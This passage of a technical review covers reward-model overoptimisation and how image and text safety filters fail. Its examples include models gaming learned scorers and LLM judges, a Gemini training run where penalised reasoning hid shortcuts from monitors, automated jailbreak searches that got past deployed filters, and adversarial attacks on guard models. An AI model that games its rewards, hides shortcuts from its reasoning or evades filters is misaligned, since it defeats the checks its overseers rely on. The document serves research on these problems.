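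In both cases, the gold rating first rose and then fell, while the small scorer's own rating kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold rating:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the scorer. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curves by trial and error. Their one real prediction was that the best-of-n curve, which they settled on with data up to $n=1{,}000$, would hold beyond that range, and it did up to $n=60{,}000$.

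Larger scorers were harder to exploit. The constants changed smoothly with scorer size, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. $\beta$ fell as the scorer grew, so the peak was higher and came after more optimization. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for all sizes. More data also helped, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not help.

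Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the generator's size had little effect on how much the learned scorer was fooled. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold rating peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scorers' ratings was almost the same.

They attribute the loss in $\alpha$ mostly to selecting on noise, as in the model $r=q+e$, and the loss in $\beta$ mostly to replies unlike those the scorer learned from. The second explanation is more convincing for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because best-of-n candidates all come from the original model. Rare large errors on ordinary samples can also turn the curve downward, as the table above illustrates.

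The set-up probably understates the problem for real systems, because it measures how far a small scorer departs from the gold scorer but not how far the gold scorer departs from human judgment. The scorers also share an architecture, so they may make some of the same errors, and an exploit that fools both the small scorer and the gold scorer counts as a gain in quality.

### What later work confirms and revises

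Some newer methods, such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), skip the separate scorer and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4 served as the gold scorer by choosing between replies, but language models also have weaknesses as judges. The fall remained after correcting for the length of replies, a well-known bias of preference scorers.

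Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL distance, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If quality is Gaussian, they prove that the average gain is at most

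$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit applies to any search and matches the earlier figure of about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations for the top of $n$ Gaussian draws, with $K$ roughly $\log n$. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and carry no information about the rest, so the best possible choice is the top response among the roughly $2pM$ relevant ones in the data. Optimising beyond $K\approx\log(pM)$ cannot help.

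The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold rating that best-of-n reached for each number of comparisons $M$. For the smallest scorer, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The growth is clearly very slow, but its exact form is less certain, because a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons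 from the effect of more varied prompts.

The theorem explains why the gain stops growing but not why quality falls. To show that the bound is nearly reachable, the proof uses an ideal scorer, which rates each response at its expected quality given the data. With this scorer, the average rating always equals the average quality, so optimising harder never lowers average quality. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from the ways trained scorers differ from this ideal.

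One way to correct a scorer is to retrain it on human judgements of the optimised output. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new scorer for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold rating, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes retraining as slowing the decline, with smaller gains each round.

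### Steering text away from toxicity

Classifier guidance can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move the word "cat" slightly towards "dog", because there are no words in between. A scorer's gradient can still be computed for the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, but following it usually leads to numbers that don't correspond to any word.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, avoid this by steering the language model's hidden states, the internal activations that encode the text so far. Before each new word, a small classifier uses these states to estimate the probability that the text has a wanted property, such as a positive tone. The method shifts the states along the gradient of that probability, and the language model generates the next word from the shifted states. The output always consists of real words, but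 Dathathri and colleagues warn that without safeguards the method soon produces the text equivalent of fooling images. To prevent this, they add a KL penalty and blend the shifted model's predictions with the original's.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of steering alongside two simpler measures, filtering the training data and filtering the output. All three use a learned toxicity scorer and aim for a low score. The automatic toxicity scores fell a great deal, but after strong interventions, human raters often disagreed with the scorer about the texts it still rated as highly toxic.

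That disagreement is weaker evidence of exploitation than it may seem, because the share of flags that are right falls when toxic text becomes rarer, even if the scorer is no worse than before. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and the scorer flags 90 of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. Then 83% of its flags are right. If an intervention leaves only five toxic texts, and the scorer flags four of them and still 2% of the harmless ones, only 17% of its flags are right.

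The side effects are better evidence. The treated models became worse at predicting harmless text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. Toxicity scorers tend to rate text as more toxic when it names such groups, partly because the names are common in abusive comments. A language model can therefore lower its toxicity score by avoiding the subject, without making its text less harmful.

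### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the scorer. When a model is trained on mathematics problems, for example, a judge model compares each answer with the reference solution and marks it right or wrong. Checking answers with fixed rules takes less computation, but it often misses correct answers written in an unusual form.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that LLM judges often accept nearly empty answers, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase for opening a solution. The problem was discovered when a training run collapsed and the model being trained wrote only short openers, which the judge kept rewarding. Reinforcement learning had led the model to this weakness using only the judge's verdicts, not its gradients.

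*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, reports false positive rates as high as 80–90%, meaning that the judge accepted that share of these worthless answers. The review lists GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 among the judges tested, along with open models of around 70 billion parameters. These are worst-case rates, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. But the worst case matters more than the average, because training only has to find one empty answer that the judge accepts.

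To fix this, the researchers cut model-written solutions off near the beginning, labelled the fragments as wrong, and retrained the judge with them added to its training data. This greatly reduced the false positives. A new search against the retrained judge might still find a different kind of empty answer, since new searches kept succeeding after Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit classifier on fooling images.

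### Image generators trained on preference scores

The same problem occurs when image generators are trained with reinforcement learning. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a preference scorer from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 comparisons. It agreed with people's choices in 71.5% of pairs, averaged over four test sets. They then fine-tuned the same generator on the scorer's ratings and used PickScore as a control scorer.

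Both scores rose at first. Later the control score levelled off or fell, and the images changed in two ways. The generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, because the scorer tended to rate pictures of people higher. It also drifted toward an anime or illustrated style whenever the prompt did not ask for realism. Neither change requires an adversarial pattern, since an illustration with a person in it is an ordinary image.

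*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes similar results with other preference scorers. The generators kept producing the same few styles, colours and layouts. Training on GenEval had worse side effects. The images contained the requested objects, but the backgrounds became very plain or disappeared, since GenEval does not check them.

Training on GenEval together with a preference score brought back richer scenes but lowered accuracy somewhat. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.924 on GenEval when trained with three equally weighted scorers, compared with 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone. Combining scorers delayed the shortcuts, but they could still take over with long enough training, and Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early.

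### Does a KL penalty prevent it?

The usual safeguard in fine-tuning is the $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ penalty, where $\beta$ is again the penalty's weight, not the constant in Gao and colleagues' curves. Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalty at about the same reward. The penalised runs took longer to reach that reward, but their images had similar faults. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays exploitation, though they give no measurements for this comparison. Liu and colleagues also report that a KL penalty delays the onset.

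Gao and colleagues had already measured something similar in text. At a given KL distance, runs with a penalty reached a higher rating from the small scorer but no measurably higher gold rating. The penalty acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

A penalty can also limit how far training goes, not just slow it down. The reward tilt with $\lambda=1/\beta$ is the distribution that best balances the average rating against the penalty, so even endless training should not go past it. If the penalty is heavy enough, the generator may never reach the reward at which the faults become obvious. But the tilt depends only on the rating, so the penalty holds back real improvements as well as spurious ones.

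Two generators with the same score can also differ a lot on other metrics. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each reached about 6.0 on an automatic aesthetic score, then compared the results on other metrics. DDPO is plain reinforcement learning, DPOK adds a KL penalty, and SGPO, their own method, uses the aesthetic score only in the middle part of sampling. LPIPS measures how varied the images are, and ImageReward is a separate preference scorer.

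| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.514 | 0.916 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 0.897 | 95.15 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 0.793 | 63.31 | 0.643 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 0.998 | 49.36 | 0.653 |

DPOK has a much better FID than DDPO and more varied images, which suggests that a penalty can help even at equal reward. But the original model has no FID in this comparison, presumably because its own images are the reference. If so, a low FID just means that the generator has stayed close to the original, which is what a KL penalty encourages. DPOK also does worse than DDPO on ImageReward, and the two methods differ in more than the penalty.

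SGPO does best on all three other metrics. It also pulls the generator back toward the original model in the last sampling steps, which would lower its FID in the same way, but that doesn't explain why its ImageReward is higher than the original model's. When Yan and colleagues pushed the aesthetic score beyond about 7, SGPO's results on the other metrics also began to get worse.

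## Is getting past a safety filter the same problem?

Someone trying to get past an output filter also searches for inputs that a scorer misjudges, but the content has to stay harmful while its score falls. Evasion is therefore a more constrained search than steering, though sometimes only slightly.

### Steering and evasion as optimisation problems

Steering looks for outputs $x$ with a high value of

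$$\log p(x)+\lambda r(x),$$

where $p$ is the base generator's density and $r$ the rating. For evasion, let $h(x)$ be the filter's harm score, $\tau$ its threshold, $H(x)$ the true harm, and $U(x)$ the usefulness of the output to the person who wants it. That person needs an $x$ with

$$h(x)\le\tau,\qquad H(x)\ge H_{\min},\qquad U(x)\ge U_{\min}.$$

Steering a generator can raise its rating by making its images better, so part of the increase is usually real. Making content less harmful would similarly lower its harm score, but the second condition rules this out, so every successful evasion depends on a scorer error.

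Evasion is easier in other ways. The score only has to fall below the threshold, and a single success may be enough. If a filter wrongly passes 5% of harmful outputs and its errors are independent, 20 attempts have a 64% chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of getting at least one output through. When one attempt fails, others at the same content tend to fail too, so the real figure is probably lower.

The two-input example illustrates how much harder it is to lower a filter's score when the true harm must stay the same. The true harm is $x_1$, the filter's score is $x_1+3x_2$, and the score has to fall by 1. With no condition on harm, the smallest change that achieves this has length $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$. If $x_1$ must stay fixed, $x_2$ has to fall by 0.33, which is only 5% longer. For a better scorer, $x_1+0.1x_2$, the same condition makes the change ten times longer, from 1.0 to 10. In this example,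 the condition multiplies the length by $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the share of the squared gradient that points off-manifold. A scorer with a badly misaligned gradient is therefore nearly as easy to evade as to exploit by steering.

Real content also varies in many ways unrelated to harm, such as the background of a picture or the style of a text. Changing these features can also help an output evade a filter, so an evading output may be perfectly realistic.

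Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat weakness to adversarial inputs as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. The law applies to steering too. They also sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve, and object that most research on defences assumes a tiny change to a given photograph, a limit real evaders rarely face. People who watch a pirated stream of a boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a wide border, and a spammer can write the whole message from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system where an attack would have to be undetectable to the eye. Robust accuracy within 8/255 per colour value is therefore weak evidence that a filter is hard to evade, since an evader can change the image by much more.

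It also matters who moves first. If attackers settle on a method before the developer trains the filter, the developer can train it on examples of that method. But usually the filter comes first and the attackers adapt to it, so no fixed set of examples covers what they will try next.

### Access to the filter

Guidance uses the scorer's gradient, but someone using a commercial chatbot typically learns only whether the filter blocked a reply. Even with a numerical score, estimating the gradient for a 224×224 image one color value at a time would take 150,528 queries, and a yes-or-no answer carries much less information than a number. Limits on queries therefore slow a search down but don't make it impossible, since reinforcement learning also finds a scorer's weaknesses from ratings alone.

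Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this on filters deployed by their own company, Anthropic. They ran an automated search that used only the filter's answers, then tried what it found on 25 harmful biology requests with three protected models. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the filter (92% means it blocked two of the 25). The test is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that keeping a filter's weights secret is not sufficient protection.

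It also matters whether a person can alter the output directly. A user who can only write a prompt $c$ has to find one that makes a suitable output likely:

$$\max_c\;P\big(h(x)\le\tau,\;H(x)\ge H_{\min},\;U(x)\ge U_{\min}\,\big|\,c\big).$$

Here the user can reach the filter only through the generator. As with best-of-$n$ selection, this mostly limits the user to errors the filter makes on ordinary output, and the generator may also refuse the request. Someone who uploads a picture can set every pixel directly. A filter that reads both the prompt and the reply is in between, because the user writes part of its input.

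### Pixels and words

Evasion runs into the same difficulty with text as steering does, because words can't change by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 5 million ways to replace a single word in a 100-word text, and a gradient is only a rough guide to which would lower the score most. But an evader can reword a text completely and keep its meaning, so they may lose little by making large changes.

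*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reviews attacks that use diffusion models. One of its categories is classifier guidance, so the same method can be used to steer generation or to carry out an attack. The review lists eighteen papers on attacking image classifiers and four on attacking language models. I think that difference is weak evidence about text filters, because diffusion models were established for images well before text and the count leaves out most other kinds of attack.

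### How much usefulness is lost

Getting past a filter is of little use if the answer is wrong. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures what it costs in accuracy:

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the model's accuracy without safeguards or a jailbreak and $A_J$ its accuracy when the jailbreak succeeds. A fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%.

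A high tax would mean that the condition on $U$ protects people even when the filter fails. Zhu and colleagues found that this protection shrinks as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of biology questions and compared accuracy with and without each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the request, and the weaker models often failed to decipher it.

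The automated search reduced accuracy even less, by about 2% for Opus 4.6 with long reasoning. Some of its results lowered the filter's harm score more than others, but those with the lowest scores lost no more accuracy than the rest. So in this case there was no visible trade-off between $h$ and $U$.

The loss was larger on harder tasks. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task, a subset of the jailbreaks caused a 40% loss.

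Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters, so 7.7% is not the typical loss from a successful evasion. Zhu and colleagues also used harmless questions in place of harmful ones and kept the best result from ten ways of asking each. Keeping the best result makes the loss look smaller, although a determined person would also try several ways.

### Safe images flagged as unsafe

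A scorer's weakness can also work in the other direction. An attacker can take a harmless image and raise its harm score until the filter blocks it:

$$h(x+\delta)>\tau,\qquad H(x+\delta)\approx0,\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

The bound on each colour value makes sense here because the attacker wants people to keep sharing the picture without noticing anything wrong.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues tested this on four multimodal guard models, which screen an image and its accompanying text before another model receives them. They took everyday photographs from two collections and used full access to each guard's weights to alter them. The attacker in their scenario does not know what users will later ask about a picture, so they tested the altered images with new requests, such as asking for an edit.

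The guards flagged almost none of the original images as unsafe. They flagged between 70.4% and 80.6% of the altered images when each colour value changed by up to 8/255, and between 75.6% and 85.9% when the limit was 16/255. Compressing the images as JPEGs helped only a little, and smoothing them cut one guard's rate from 78.4% to 61.4%.

Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, which may be too strong at the larger limit of 16/255. LPIPS, a network's estimate of how different two images look, rose from 0.21 at 8/255 to 0.31 at 16/255.

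Only 0.7% to 3.7% of the altered images also fooled a guard they were not made for. That is far below the 45% to 72% that Collins and colleagues found for images made with one ImageNet classifier and tested on others. Shi and colleagues attribute the low rate to the guards' different vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into internal activations. The experiments also differ in that the ImageNet classifiers share training data, and that Collins and colleagues generated whole new images, whereas Shi and colleagues made small changes to existing ones. Transfer between filters probably depends on how much they have in common. A low transfer rate for false alarms also doesn't guarantee a low transfer rate for evasion.

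When a harmless holiday photograph sets off the filter, the user gets a refusal, perhaps with a notice that the picture breaks a rule on violent crime. About 80% of the time, Shi and colleagues could choose which category of violation the filter falsely reported. They warn that a service may then take action against the user's account, and that frustrated users may turn the filter off where they can.

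False alarms are common even without an attacker. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, and a filter passes 5% of the harmful outputs and 95% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it blocks 95 harmful and 45 harmless ones, so about a third of its blocks are mistakes. If only 1% of outputs are harmful, 84% of its blocks are mistakes. Lowering the blocking threshold to stop evasion would add more false alarms.

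### One scorer for steering and filtering

A developer with a good harm scorer may want to use it twice, first to train the generator to produce less harmful output and then to filter what it produces. But training against the scorer can teach the generator to produce the harmful outputs that the filter misses.

Take the same filter and 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. Used only as a filter, it passes 5 harmful and 855 harmless outputs, so about 0.6% of what users receive is harmful. Now suppose the developer first trains the generator against this filter until everything passes. The 95 harmful outputs that the filter would have blocked must have changed somehow. Some may have become harmless, while others may just have become harder to detect. If harmless outputs stay harmless, the result depends on that split:

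| Use of the scorer | Harmful outputs delivered | Harmless outputs delivered | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| Training, no real improvement | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Training, half of the changes real | 52.5 | 947.5 | 5.3% |
| Training, 90% of the changes real | 14.5 | 985.5 | 1.5% |

To match the filter's 0.6%, about 99% of the changes would have to be real. The filter's pass rate would be 100% in all three cases of training. But training wastes no harmless outputs, so a developer might accept a slightly higher share of harmful ones.

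The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the same argument about testing whole AI systems. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an AI with the intended goals, and a test passes 90% of those AIs and 10% of the others. A developer who discards every AI that fails, and tries another method until one passes, has a 50% chance of ending up with an AI that has the intended goals. If the developer instead trains on the test, and a bad AI needs only a small change to pass, that chance probably stays near 10%. The 50% figure follows from Bayes' theorem, but the 10% figure is a guess about training, as the post acknowledges.

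The same reasoning applies to a filter that replaces each blocked output with a new one from an unchanged generator. The harmful share stays at 0.6% however many times the system tries, because each new output is an independent draw.

One reader objected that the methods may not be independent, and that testing helps less if nearly all of them work or nearly none do. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects a strict division between measures for training and measures for testing, arguing that some are more useful in training and others when held back for testing. That seems right for harm scorers too. Training on one is worthwhile if it removes a lot of real harm, but the developer then needs another scorer to check whether it did.

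An equally accurate second filter that was not used in the training would bring the worst case in the table back from 10% to 0.6%. If half of the harmful outputs that get past the first filter also fool the second, the share is 5.5%. As with control scorers, the benefit depends on the two filters making different mistakes.

A training accident at Google resembles the double-use problem, although nobody was trying to evade a filter. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning earning the training reward without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

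Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

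If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80, or by about 10%. So the 61% drop mostly reflects less talk about shortcuts, and someone relying on the reasoning to count them would have wrongly thought the problem was shrinking.

The run was small and not part of any production model. The comparison is evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, but the penalty may not have caused the 26% rise, since models can also learn more shortcuts in ordinary training. The analogy with output filters is also loose. The model could leave a shortcut out of its reasoning without changing the solution, whereas a harmful output has to get past a filter that checks the output itself, which is probably harder.

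## How do image safety filters hold up under adversarial testing?

Random noise hardly affects the most-tested image filters, but a change of the same size chosen using a filter's own gradient fools many of them almost every time. The filters also make plenty of mistakes on unaltered images, and those mistakes have different causes and remedies.

### Three kinds of filter

Most image filters start from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The usual choice is CLIP, which has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$. Its training puts an image's embedding close to that of its caption, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

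The simplest design puts a small classifier on top of the encoder and trains it on images labelled safe or unsafe. LAION, which publishes huge collections of captioned images, cleans its data with this kind of detector.

A second design works from a list of banned concepts, each described by a phrase $c$. It blocks an image $x$ if

$$\cos(\phi(x),\psi(c))>\Gamma_c$$

for any phrase on the list, where $\Gamma_c$ is that concept's threshold. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter appears to work like this, although outside researchers had to infer the design.

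The third design prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the image is safe. A developer can change the policy by rewriting the prompt, but each judgment takes far more computation.

### Mistakes on unaltered images

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared all three designs. They searched for unsafe keywords in LAION-5B, which contains real images from the web, and Lexica, which contains generated ones. Three of them labelled the results by hand, using eleven categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator. After they dropped images too unclear to judge, 10,146 remained, 4,048 of them unsafe. The labellers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the filters' apparent errors are probably disagreements about the rules.

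Five of the eight filters were conventional. Q16, MultiHeaded, NSFW Detector and Stable Diffusion's filter all build on CLIP, while NudeNet was trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled images. The other three used the vision-language models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, with a small language model to turn their answers into "safe" or "unsafe".

The benchmark's main measure is the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

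where $P$ is the share of flagged images that are really unsafe and $R$ is the share of unsafe images that the filter flags. GPT-4V had the best overall F1, 0.709, but with the simplest wording of the question it got only 0.61. It also took about 50 minutes and $20 to judge 1,000 images. Most of the conventional filters cover only a few of the eleven categories.

F1 can be a poor guide for a developer who mainly wants to avoid missing harmful images. On hateful images, Q16 had a higher F1 than GPT-4V (0.533 vs. 0.423) but missed 30.6% of them, while GPT-4V missed 14.4%. GPT-4V's F1 was lower because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images, compared with 16.6% for Q16.

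Several filters did worse on generated images than on real ones. For sexual content, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.833 to 0.727, and that of NSFW Detector fell from 0.783 to 0.678. The score of MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815. This pattern is consistent with distribution shift, a difference between the images a filter was trained on and those it classifies.

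The real and generated images also differ in content, so Qu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They changed the style and layout of real unsafe images, checked by hand that the content had not changed, and found that three filters trained on real images generally got worse as the changes grew. The test used only 17 original images. Failures of this kind can occur without an attacker, and training on the new kind of image should reduce them.

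### Random noise and chosen changes

To separate these two kinds of failure, Qu and colleagues attacked only images that a filter had already judged correctly. For each filter, they drew three random samples of 500 such images and changed each colour value by at most 0.01 of the brightness range, or about 2.6 levels in an 8-bit file. They used FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, and allowed PGD and DeepFool up to 100 steps. The baseline was random noise under the same bound.

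The table gives the percentage of real images that each filter still judged correctly.

| Filter | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0 | 70.7 | 0.1 | 32.1 | 50.7 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 100.0 | 60.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 41.3 |
| NSFW Detector | 99.9 | 60.3 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 |
| NudeNet | 100.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 29.9 |
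| LLaVA | 94.5 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 45.8 | 72.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 16.3 | 56.3 |

The random-noise column shows that these filters cope with noise almost perfectly, so the direction of the change must be what fools them, rather than any slight degradation of the picture. The linear scorer with 150,528 small weights behaved the same way.

The averages that Qu and colleagues report as their main result overstate the filters' robustness because they include the noise column. The conventional filters average 29.9% to 50.7% on real images and 29.0% to 44.4% on generated ones. Without the noise column, these ranges fall to 7–34% and 5–26%. Even these averages are generous, since an attacker would use whichever method works best. Under PGD, no conventional filter scored above 0.3% on either kind of image.

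The vision-language models look much more robust, with averages of 56.3% to 72.5% on real images and 63.4% to 66.6% on generated ones, but the test may overstate their lead. PGD was the strongest attack on every conventional filter, but DeepFool did much better against both vision-language models, which suggests that PGD missed some of their weaknesses. LLaVA and InstructBLIP also judged fewer images correctly before the attack (their overall F1 scores were 0.549 and 0.559), and the test counts only those images. GPT-4V, the most accurate filter, was not tested because its gradients are not public. Shi and colleagues' attack on four multimodal guard models usually succeeded, although it allowed changes about three times as large.

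Qu and colleagues also built their own filter, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of their images. On the remaining images it had an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V, and it kept 92.6% accuracy under PGD. That is a surprisingly large gain in robustness for training that included no adversarial examples. The gain may be real, or the model may be so confident that its gradients are close to zero, which can cause a gradient-based attack like PGD to get stuck. Running PGD for longer and trying an attack that needs no gradients would help distinguish between these explanations.

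### A robust image encoder

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, made the encoder itself robust. At each training step, an attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that moves an image's embedding furthest from the one the original CLIP gives it. Training then adjusts the new encoder $\phi$ to bring the embedding back:

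$$\min_\phi\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|^2.$$

This needs no labels, and because the embeddings stay close to the original ones, the new encoder can replace CLIP in existing systems.

The researchers turned the encoder into a filter by giving each new image the label of its nearest neighbour in a small pool of labelled images. To attack the filter, they changed each of an image's colour values by up to 8/255 to move its embedding toward those of 16 images from the opposite class. The attacker has grey-box access, meaning they know the encoder but have never seen the labelled pool. The researchers attacked the LAION detector in the same way, using its encoder but not the small classifier on top.

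| Filter | Safe images passed | Unsafe images caught | Safe passed, attacked | Unsafe caught, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION detector and robust CLIP | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

Under a grey-box attack, the LAION detector's accuracy on unsafe images was 28.2%, compared with 82.8% for the robust encoder. A stronger attack with full white-box access reduced the LAION detector's accuracy to 0%, but that figure isn't comparable with the robust encoder's 82.8% because the attacks differed.

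The robust filter wrongly flags 7.8% of safe images, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector. If 30 of every 1,000 images are unsafe, both catch nearly all of them, but the robust filter also removes about 76 harmless images and the LAION detector about 17. Robust training accounts for only part of the increase, since ordinary CLIP with the same nearest-neighbour rule flags 4.6% of safe images. The LAION detector was trained on 240,000 labelled images, while the pool contained fewer than 1% as many, so a larger pool might reduce false alarms.

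The last row of the table shows the results of blocking an image if either filter flags it. This raises the share of attacked unsafe images caught from 82.8% to 91.0%, but the whole gain depends on the LAION detector, which a white-box attacker can defeat completely. An attacker can also cause false alarms very easily, because fooling one of the two filters is enough to block a safe image. The combination passes only 9.3% of the altered safe images.

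Croce and colleagues did run the two checks on attack strength. When they raised the number of attack steps from 50 to 1,000, the robust encoder's accuracy stayed at 74.3% on a test of which of two pictures looks more like a third. A gradient-free attack with 5,000 queries per image found no further failures. On unaltered images, the robust encoder agreed with people's choices more often than ordinary CLIP did (90.6% against 87.2%), so robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. However, the robust encoder was less accurate at sorting images into named classes.

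A robust image encoder doesn't protect against attacks on text, which matters for filters that also read the user's prompt. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder in a similar way to withstand small spelling changes. This raised the encoder's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. Only models with robust encoders for both images and text withstood attacks on both.

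### Better gradients from the same training

Srinivas and colleagues linked robustness to gradients that point along the data manifold, and Kawar and colleagues used a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model. The robust CLIP encoder directly links those results to safety filters. Croce and colleagues started from a slightly noisy grey image and followed the encoder's gradient to make the image's embedding match that of a given photograph. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP, but the robust encoder produced the right subject, colours and layout, and sometimes even small lettering. It also produced recognisable, though less realistic, pictures when they matched the embedding of a text description instead.

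They then had other encoders compare 100 such reconstructions with the original photographs. One was DINO, which can serve as a control because it is trained by a different method that uses no text. Ordinary CLIP gave its own reconstructions an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but DINO gave them 0.07. The robust encoder gave its own reconstructions 1.00, and DINO gave them 0.43. Both encoders therefore overrate images optimised against them, but much more of the robust encoder's gain reflects real similarity to the originals.

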